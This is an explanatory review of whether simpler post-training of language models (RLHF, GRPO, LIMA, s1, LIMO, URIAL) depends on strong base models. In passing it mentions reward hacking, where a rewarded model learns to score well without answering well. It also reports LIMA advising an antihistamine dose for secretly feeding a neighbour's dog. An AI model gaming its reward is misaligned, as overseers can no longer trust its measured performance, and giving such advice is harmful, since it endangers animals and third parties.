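# Strong base models as the precondition for simpler post-training of language models

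## How language models are post-trained, and which steps were dropped

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program generates new text by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*. *Post-training* is all the later training that shapes how the model answers.

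In 2022, post-training took tens of thousands of prompts with human-written answers or human rankings, and several neural networks running at once. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers produced assistants and reasoning models with only a thousand examples, a fixed prompt, or a reward for correct answers. They disagree about what made this possible. One explanation is that the simple methods work only on base models that are already capable, so simplification had to wait for better pretraining, and the more complex pipeline was a sensible response to weaker models. Another is that the simple methods would have worked all along, and the complex pipeline was partly unnecessary.

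### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text, and a text that opens with a question can continue in many ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. Asked what one list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options. Asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more requests for stories. These replies are reasonable predictions of text, because exam papers and lists of writing exercises look like this.

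The authors chose these prompts to show the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. The model could therefore answer it, but not reliably. Researchers use *elicitation* to mean getting a model to use an ability it already has, rather than teaching it a new one.

### Pretraining, mid-training, post-training

Post-training can take much less time and computation than the training before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, from an Allen Institute for AI project that published everything. The model went through about 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, then mid-training in runs of 100 billion tokens, then another 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle. These stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics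 processors, while post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs at different settings. The gap was wider for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues put its pretraining at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second) and the supervised and reinforcement stages at 4.9 and 60, together under 2 per cent of the pretraining computation.

*Mid-training* is the least settled of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one with more specialised data such as code, mathematics and instructions. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers usually switch to cleaner data in this phase while lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's weights, to nearly zero.

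Most researchers still call the model that comes out of mid-training a base model. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into their mid-training mix to prepare for post-training. Skipping supervised training on such a base model omits less than it seems, because the model has already seen some of the same material in mid-training.

### The pipeline of 2022

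Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models in three steps, with about 40 contractors supplying the human part.

The first step was *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. Contractors wrote these answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts.

Next came a reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team took a fine-tuned model of 6 billion parameters, changed its output to a single number, and trained it to minimise

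$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the rejected answer, and $r_\theta$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, so the loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's.

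The last step was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its own outputs. The fine-tuned model, called the policy in this role, answered about 31,000 further prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. The Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm then made high-scoring answers more probable. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, counts four models in this arrangement: the policy, the reward model, a frozen reference copy of the fine-tuned model, and a value model, or critic. A penalty grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of the reference copy. The critic estimates from an unfinished answer what reward the finished one will earn. The *advantage* is the actual reward minus that estimate, so it is positive when an answer earns more than the critic estimated.

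The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and it worked well. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85 per cent of the time over plain GPT-3, and 71 per cent of the time over GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, so a prompt closed part of the gap even in 2022.

### What later methods removed

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) observe in *Tülu 3* that the leading post-training recipes grew more complicated after InstructGPT, with several rounds of training and a mixture of algorithms. The simplifications came instead from separate projects, each of which left out something different.

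- Most of the examples went in 2023, when the LIMA project fine-tuned a model on a thousand answers and used no human rankings.
- All weight updates went in work that puts a fixed prompt in front of the user's question and leaves the base model as it is.
- The reward model went in two ways. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), as *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises it, trains on preference pairs without first learning a reward function. For questions with a definite answer, a checking program can replace the reward model outright.
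- The value model went with an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which compares several answers to the same question instead of predicting the reward.
- The supervised stage went with R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight from a base model. This practice is now called *zero RL*.
- Step-by-step rewards and tree search were never part of the InstructGPT pipeline, but many researchers expected reasoning models to need them. DeepSeek tried both and gave them up.

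The DeepSeek-AI team explains that last decision in a supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Rewarding each step of a solution requires someone to define a step and judge whether it is right. Using a trained model as the judge invites *reward hacking*, where the model being rewarded learns to score well without answering well. Tree search, which explores many partial solutions and pursues the promising ones, struggled because there are far more possible texts than chess positions. The team adds that its failures do not prove these methods useless.

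The leading models still used some of the steps that simpler methods dropped. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, put supervised examples back into training for the finished R1 model, along with a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 preference pairs. Olmo 3's main reasoning model goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Methods that drop a step show what a base model can do without it, but a company may still choose to include that step when training a model for release.

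### Rewards that a program can check

Lambert and colleagues introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training in which a program checks the model's answers. The model writes an answer, a program compares it with the known solution or runs it against tests, and the reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The approach suits mathematics, code and instructions with checkable constraints, but is of little use for essays.

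The usual algorithm is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the one that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. That first version still used a trained reward model and started from a supervised model; R1-Zero dropped both. In the form that *DeepSeek-R1* gives, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

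with

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid q)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $q$ is a question, $o_1,\dots,o_G$ are the $G$ answers that the model samples for it, and $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. The $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average over questions and samples.
- $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the model with its current weights $\theta$ gives to answer $o_i$. The version marked "old" is the model as it stood when it produced the samples, so $\rho_i$ measures how much more or less probable the answer has become since.
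- $A_i$ is the group advantage: the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It does the job of the value model.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the clip, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence) for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

If the model gives 16 answers and 4 are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is close to 4. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question. (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid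 dividing by zero.) Much of the argument over strong base models starts from this arithmetic. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt will produce at least one right answer in only about 15 per cent of such groups.

The clip term, which GRPO inherits from PPO, limits how much one batch of samples can change the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, training on a batch stops raising the probability of a good answer once it has risen by a fifth, and stops lowering the probability of a bad answer once it has fallen by a fifth. Clipping later became one proposed explanation for why random rewards improved some models.

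GRPO made simple training easier, but it probably isn't what made it possible. The value model in PPO is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to predict the outcome of reasoning that may later reverse itself, so dropping it saves a good deal of memory and trouble. But when the DeepSeek-AI team compared the algorithms on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO after tuning, though it did considerably worse at a common default setting. Raschka also describes a project in which ordinary PPO with right-or-wrong rewards was enough. Practitioners also change GRPO's formula freely. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the KL penalty, and DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first reinforcement stage, which leaves very little clipping.

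### How researchers score the results

*Pass@1* is a model's average chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Single attempts vary, so evaluators usually average over several sampled answers; the DeepSeek-AI team used 64 per question on its hardest mathematics test. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 1 per cent and $k$ is 100, this probability is 63 per cent, so a model with a low pass@1 can have a fairly high pass@k.

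Two benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME, recur. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest for high-school students in which each answer is a whole number. It has two fifteen-question papers a year, so one question changes a yearly score by more than three percentage points. Both tests are vulnerable to *contamination*, which occurs when test problems or their answers appear in training data. The DeepSeek-AI team removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases.

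### Three meanings of "strong"

Researchers who say that simple post-training needs a strong base model may have different things in mind.

Some people use "strong" to mean that a base model is large, or that much computation was spent on pretraining it. The DeepSeek-AI team reports in a supplement that reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME for base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but substantially improved models of 32, 230 and 671 billion. The team concludes that the method depends heavily on model capacity. However, those models differed in more than size, and the same supplement shows reinforcement learning working well on a small model. Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, against 7.9 per cent for its conventionally post-trained version.

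Some writers call a base model strong when it was trained on suitable data. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models of 3 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen model improved a great deal and Meta's Llama model barely improved, a difference that size cannot explain.

The remaining sense of "strong" is *coverage*, or how much probability the base model already gives to good answers. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete line. Training failed on models that almost never produced the line before training. They also found that a graded reward for near misses can remove this limit, so the coverage a method needs depends on the reward.

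A developer chooses a model's size and training data, but coverage is a property of the finished model and varies by task. The claim that post-training could not be simplified until models were scaled up follows only if scaling was the only practical way to get coverage.

The literature gives four main answers to how far simpler post-training depends on a strong base model. The *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches format and style. A second view is that the contents of the training data matter more than model size, so a small model trained on the right mathematical text may respond better to post-training than a larger one that wasn't. Third, experiments on partly trained models suggest that simple reinforcement learning begins to work early in pretraining, in which case the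 base model would need only modest strength. Finally, some of the evidence may be an artefact of measurement, because contamination (test questions in the training data) or a badly chosen prompt format can make even a *spurious reward*, one with little or no relation to correctness, look effective.

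## The view that pretraining does the work: small sets of examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* and gave it its usual wording. They propose that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, post-training mainly makes a helpful answer the default among the many ways a base model might continue a question.

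If this view is right, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training. The LIMA project tested this. Zhou and colleagues expected a thousand examples to suffice "given a strong pretrained language model". Their experiments are good evidence that the thousand examples worked, but much weaker evidence that the pretrained model has to be strong.

### LIMA: a thousand examples on LLaMA 65B

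The team took the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. It used no human rankings and no reinforcement learning. The examples came from five sources:

- 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, half of them from scientific and technical communities
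- 200 how-to articles from wikiHow
- 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum for writing prompts
- 50 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks
- 200 prompts that some of the authors wrote and answered themselves

Selecting the examples took considerable effort. The researchers kept only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and dropped those that were too short, too long or in the first person. They wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious, and for those they wrote partial or full refusals.

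In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answer to each of 300 new prompts with another system's answer, and chose the better one or declared a draw. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 per cent of prompts. The figure was 46 per cent against Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

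The percentages count ties as wins for LIMA, so GPT-4 was strictly better on more than half the prompts. The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative because the two models share a base and differ only in their fine-tuning. DaVinci003 has a different base model, so LIMA's lead over it could just as easily reflect better pretraining as a weakness in RLHF.

The LIMA team also graded 50 of the model's answers. They rated 50 per cent as excellent and 38 per cent as acceptable, and 12 per cent failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of these prompts resembled some training example in format, so the team put together 20 that did not. On those, 45 per cent of answers were excellent and 20 per cent failed. This is a fairly small drop, but the sample was small, and the people who wrote the test prompts had been in significant contact with those who wrote the training prompts.

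LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing guidelines. Zhou and colleagues also concede that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer. Their preference study used one answer per prompt, so it could hardly have measured this. Greater consistency may be one benefit of a longer post-training pipeline.

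The most striking evidence for the hypothesis comes from conversation. Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained a single exchange, yet the model could hold a coherent conversation for a while, though it lost track within three exchanges in 6 of 10 trials. The team then added 30 dialogues, 10 written from scratch and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained a new version from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are very unlikely to have taught a model how conversation works. It is much more plausible that LLaMA had learned this from its pretraining text and needed only a few examples to bring it out.

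### How little LIMA shows about the base model

To find out which properties of the examples mattered, the team moved to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers beat training on 2,000 unfiltered ones by half a point. Stack Exchange also beat wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt is a "how to" question. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not improve the grades.

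All of these experiments vary the examples and hold the base model fixed. Only a footnote comes close to comparing base models. It reports that in preliminary experiments 1,000 examples could tune the 7B model, but at least 2,000 made training more stable. This fits the idea that a weaker base model needs more examples, but the footnote gives no scores.

The plateau on the 7B model is some evidence against the idea that simpler post-training requires a strong base model. If a model with about a ninth of the parameters also stops improving after 2,000 examples, then large models are not the only ones that need few examples. The small model could still plateau at a much lower level, and Zhou and colleagues never grade the two sizes on a common scale. LIMA is therefore compatible with a precondition but does not establish one.

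### Style without ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) documented a more general weakness of preference tests in the same month. At the time, several groups were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reporting that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. The team fine-tuned three base models in this way, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, using up to 150 million tokens of conversations that people had posted online.

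Crowd workers were impressed. They rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the imitation models were no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes worse. The clearest case is Natural Questions, a test of factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 31 per cent:

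| Base model | Before imitation | After general ChatGPT conversations | After examples aimed at this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13 per cent of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did so 81 per cent of the time, close to the 83 per cent for a second sample from ChatGPT. Nearly all the imitations sounded authoritative, and raters without specialist knowledge often missed their errors.

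This result weakens LIMA's evidence but supports its hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues agree that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning is a light way of extracting them. Unlike the LIMA team, they varied the base model. Ratings stayed roughly flat with more imitation data but rose with larger base models. They concluded that developers of open models should improve base models instead of collecting more imitation data. They used size as a proxy for quality, but GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in more than size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scale from that of training data.

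The claim that simple methods had to wait for strong base models assumes that a more elaborate method could improve weak ones. Adding more general conversations didn't help the weaker models, but training on about 6,000 examples of the specific task did, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

### What more examples add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following, and questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

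$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

A power law has no plateau, but it can be very flat. With $b = 10$, for instance, ten times as many examples would raise accuracy by about a quarter. So accuracy could keep growing even if the first few hundred examples produced a large share of the improvement.

In their most direct challenge to LIMA, they trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of GSM8K's test problems and the other copy solved 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, judging with LIMA's instructions to raters, preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4 per cent of the problems. The judge did favour the more accurate copy on the fact-combining questions, so preference tests aren't always misleading.

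After 100 examples the models had mostly learned the required layout, but their reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to the full 7,500 mathematics problems. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis describes style well but is otherwise an oversimplification at best. They also found that fine-tuning improved a model's use of new facts. Given a recent news event in the prompt, the base model correctly answered 34 per cent of questions that needed a further step of reasoning, compared with 71 per cent for a copy first fine-tuned on such questions about older facts.

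These gains don't necessarily show that post-training creates abilities. A thousand worked problems might teach a model to reason, or they might make it more reliable at step-by-step reasoning it could already do sometimes. Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish these two possibilities, and neither can the hypothesis as originally worded, because it leaves "capabilities" undefined.

Base models that were better at a task before fine-tuning stayed better at every quantity of data. Within a family, the 70-billion-parameter models also gained more from additional examples than the small ones did. In these experiments, a strong base model made both small and large data sets more effective, which gives developers who have one a reason to collect more data as well as a reason to get by with less.

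### A definition in bits

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) is one of two later projects that tried to define "superficial" precisely. It counts as superficial whatever a base model gains when training adjusts only its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. It reports that these gains account for safe and non-toxic behaviour, but not fully for performance on mathematics and tests of truthfulness.

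Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to tie the idea to one layer. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the *conditional task complexity* is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

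Here $P$ is any program that can use the model, and $\text{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, including any prompt, training examples or adjusted weights it carries. The hypothesis is that a pretrained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. A few examples, a few changed weights and a well-chosen prompt are all ways of writing a short program, so all three can be measured by their length in bits.

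No one can compute the minimum length exactly, so the team built programs of each type and recorded the shortest one that reached each score. They used the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The pretrained models were checkpoints from the end of the first training stage, which for Olmo 3 comes before mid-training introduces instruction data.

With no adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. At the shortest lengths, the best programs were mostly prompts. Some of base models' low benchmark scores must therefore come from the models not being shown what kind of answer is expected, which may also explain part of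 the LIMA copy's 14.7 per cent.

The team then compared stages of training. Its best GSM8K score was 1.1 per cent with a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B and 67.6 per cent with the pretrained model, which needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach that score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. In these experiments, pretraining made high scores possible, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach them.

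One reason for caution is that the developers' post-training data included the training sets for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, which would inflate the post-trained models' scores. The team ran two additional tasks to separate out this effect. The measure also counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. The best score for SmolLM3 rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent after post-training, so either post-training added something or the team's search missed better ways of using the pretrained model. Finally, Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose not to specify how short a program or how high a score the hypothesis requires, so it becomes a matter of degree. This answers the objection about continued gains from data but makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

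The comparison of a random network with a pretrained one also leaves out the cases in between. SmolLM3's GSM8K score levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model, and was still lower than the score Olmo 3 7B reached with 5 million bits. This hints that simpler post-training depends on a strong base model, but the two models differ in training data as well as size.

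### From chat to competition mathematics

LIMA's examples taught a style of conversation. In early 2025, two projects used about the same number of examples to train models on problems that had seemed to need hundreds of thousands.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and collected a written-out chain of reasoning for each. They removed questions with formatting faults and those that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled across 50 subjects with a preference for long reasoning. This left 1,000 examples, and training on them took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They also added *budget forcing* to control how long the model reasons. When the model is about to stop, a program suppresses its stop marker and appends the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work.

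Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, filtered their examples even more strictly. They began with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and kept only those which much stronger reasoning models often got wrong. They chose solutions that explained the difficult steps at length and included frequent checks of the work, and ended with 817 examples.

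Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with these results:

| Project | Examples | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% (56.7% with budget forcing) | 84.0% | 92.6% (93.0%) |
| LIMO | 817 | 16.5% | 57.1% | 79.4% | 94.8% |

The starting scores on AIME differ because the s1 team took the model's single most probable answer to each of the 30 questions, while the LIMO team averaged over 16 samples. (LIMO's abstract gives the improvement on AIME as 6.5 to 57.1 per cent, but 6.5 is the score of the same model after training on 100,000 examples from another collection.)

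Both teams explain their results much as the LIMA team did. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model saw large amounts of reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning activates it. Ye and colleagues propose an *elicitation threshold*: the number of examples a model needs depends on how complete its knowledge is and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, not on how hard the task is.

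The errors in s1's training data support this view quite well. By the team's automated grading, only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions were correct, and the team deliberately kept the wrong ones. A model that improves this much from such data is probably learning a way of working, such as writing at length and rechecking steps, more than it is learning mathematics.

It is less clear whether a strong model can benefit from more than a thousand examples. The s1 team also trained on its full pool of 59,000 and scored 53.3 per cent on AIME, against 50.0 for the selected thousand. With only 30 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of using the full pool runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the test could have missed a substantial benefit. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples and reached 72.6 per cent.

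Selection matters when the number of examples is small. Training on a random thousand examples from the s1 pool gave 36.7 per cent on AIME. Ye and colleagues' 817 examples also beat 114,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which brought the same Qwen model to 50.2 per cent. But *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters improved steadily on tasks that combine knowledge and reasoning as the training set grew from 1,000 to 500,000 examples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also kept improving up to 100,000 examples, the largest set it was trained on. Small sets may therefore be enough partly because the task is competition mathematics, where the Qwen models were already strong.

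### Where the examples came from

Neither project started from a base model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through Alibaba's post-training, so the thousand examples supplemented a conventional pipeline rather than replacing it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the s1 result as revealing that reasoning is latent in pretrained weights, but Alibaba's post-training may have supplied part of that reasoning ability.

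Many of the examples also came from stronger models. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, wrote all the reasoning in s1's data. Gemini scored 60.0 per cent on AIME, and s1 with budget forcing came close. The team's improved version, s1.1, uses reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). LIMO's solutions came from official answer keys, human experts, R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself.

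The quality of the solutions made a large difference. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades, and the model trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME than the one trained on the worst. In another experiment, they used R1 to write every solution because they considered its solutions the best available, and a model trained on only 500 past AIME problems reached 51.5 per cent. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) gets strong results from 800 examples and treats the choice of teacher model as a step in the method.

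These projects did use few examples, but that count leaves out most of the effort. Someone had to train R1 or Gemini by large-scale reinforcement learning before anyone could collect a thousand of its solutions. The projects simplified the last stage of training for teams that could borrow from a more expensively trained model. People wrote LIMA's examples, so it is cleaner evidence that a base model can do without the rest of the pipeline, at least for conversation.

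### Equal size, different pretraining

LIMO, unlike LIMA, tests how the quality of pretraining affects the result. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 817 examples. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on better data, especially in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0 per cent on AIME and Qwen2.5 scored 57.1 per cent. On MATH-500, Qwen1.5 scored 60.4 per cent and Qwen2.5 scored 94.8 per cent.

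The difference in results is not due to pretraining alone, because both models had already been through post-training, which presumably improved between versions too. Ye and colleagues also give no score for Qwen1.5 before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether it learned little or started far behind. This makes the MATH-500 result nearly uninterpretable, because Qwen2.5 already scored 79.4 per cent before training on the 817 examples.

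The missing score matters less on AIME. Qwen1.5 finished at 10.0 per cent, so it can't have gained more than 10 points. Qwen2.5 gained about 41 points from the same examples, at least four times as much, and the number of parameters cannot explain the difference. This is fairly good evidence that the method depends more on what a model has learned beforehand than on its size.

*Input-Time Scaling* (2025), from another team, also supports this view. It reports that Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the LIMO examples, scored 2.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and 58.8 on MATH. Llama-3.1-8B is both smaller than the original LIMO model and from a different family, so the result can't show which difference caused the lower scores.

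Ye and colleagues use their comparison to explain why LIMO came two years after LIMA. By their figures, Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. They add that researchers first had to discover how much models gain from reasoning at length before answering. Their method suggests that they also needed a strong model to write the example solutions. R1 appeared in January 2025, a month before LIMO, and nothing like it was available in 2023. However, Qwen1.5 was trained on the same solutions and still reached only 10 per cent, so good solutions were not enough without a base model that could learn from them.

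## Aligning a base model by its prompt alone

LIMA's thousand examples still changed the base model's weights. If post-training mainly brings out a style the model already has, showing it that style in the prompt might be enough. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this with URIAL, a fixed text of about a thousand tokens placed before every question. URIAL uses *in-context learning*, in which a model follows the pattern of examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

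### Where a tuned model departs from its base

The team first measured how much ordinary post-training changes a model's choice of tokens. It compared a base model with its tuned version, for example Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 7B Chat, in four steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always taking its most probable next token (*greedy decoding*).
2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the question and everything the tuned model has written so far.
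3. The base model ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The rank of the token that the tuned model actually wrote is its *base rank*, $\eta$.
4. A position is *unshifted* if $\eta = 1$, *marginal* if $\eta$ is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if $\eta > 3$.

Here is an invented illustration. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the tuned model answers "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the base ranks might be:

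| Token | Great | question | ! | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Canberra | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rank | 60 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Great" is shifted, the exclamation mark is marginal, and the other eight tokens are unshifted. On its own, the base model might have continued with another quiz question. After "Great", the base model's top choices match almost every later token, including those that give the fact the user wanted.

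Across 1,000 questions, 77.7 per cent of the chat model's tokens were also the first choice of Llama 2 7B, and 92.2 per cent were in its top three. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only about 5 to 8 per cent of tokens shifted. Many of these were polite openings ("Thank"), list openers ("Here"), connectives ("However"), and words that begin a refusal ("cannot", "sorry"). Names, numbers and other facts were mostly unshifted. When the chat model used the base model's second or third choice, the difference could be slight. In an answer about who created Superman, the chat model wrote "artists" where the base model ranked "writers" first and "artists" third.

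Shifts were most common at the start of an answer. Before the answer begins, the base model has many plausible ways to continue, and the first few words rule most of them out. After about five tokens, the average base rank of the tuned model's choices fell below 5. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* also finds most of the change in the opening positions. In one of its examples, starting with "To find" was enough to turn a blunt answer into a step-by-step one.

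This method overstates how similar the two models are, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model wrote. It shows that a base model can continue a good answer, but not that it would have started one. Counting tokens also treats every token as equally important.

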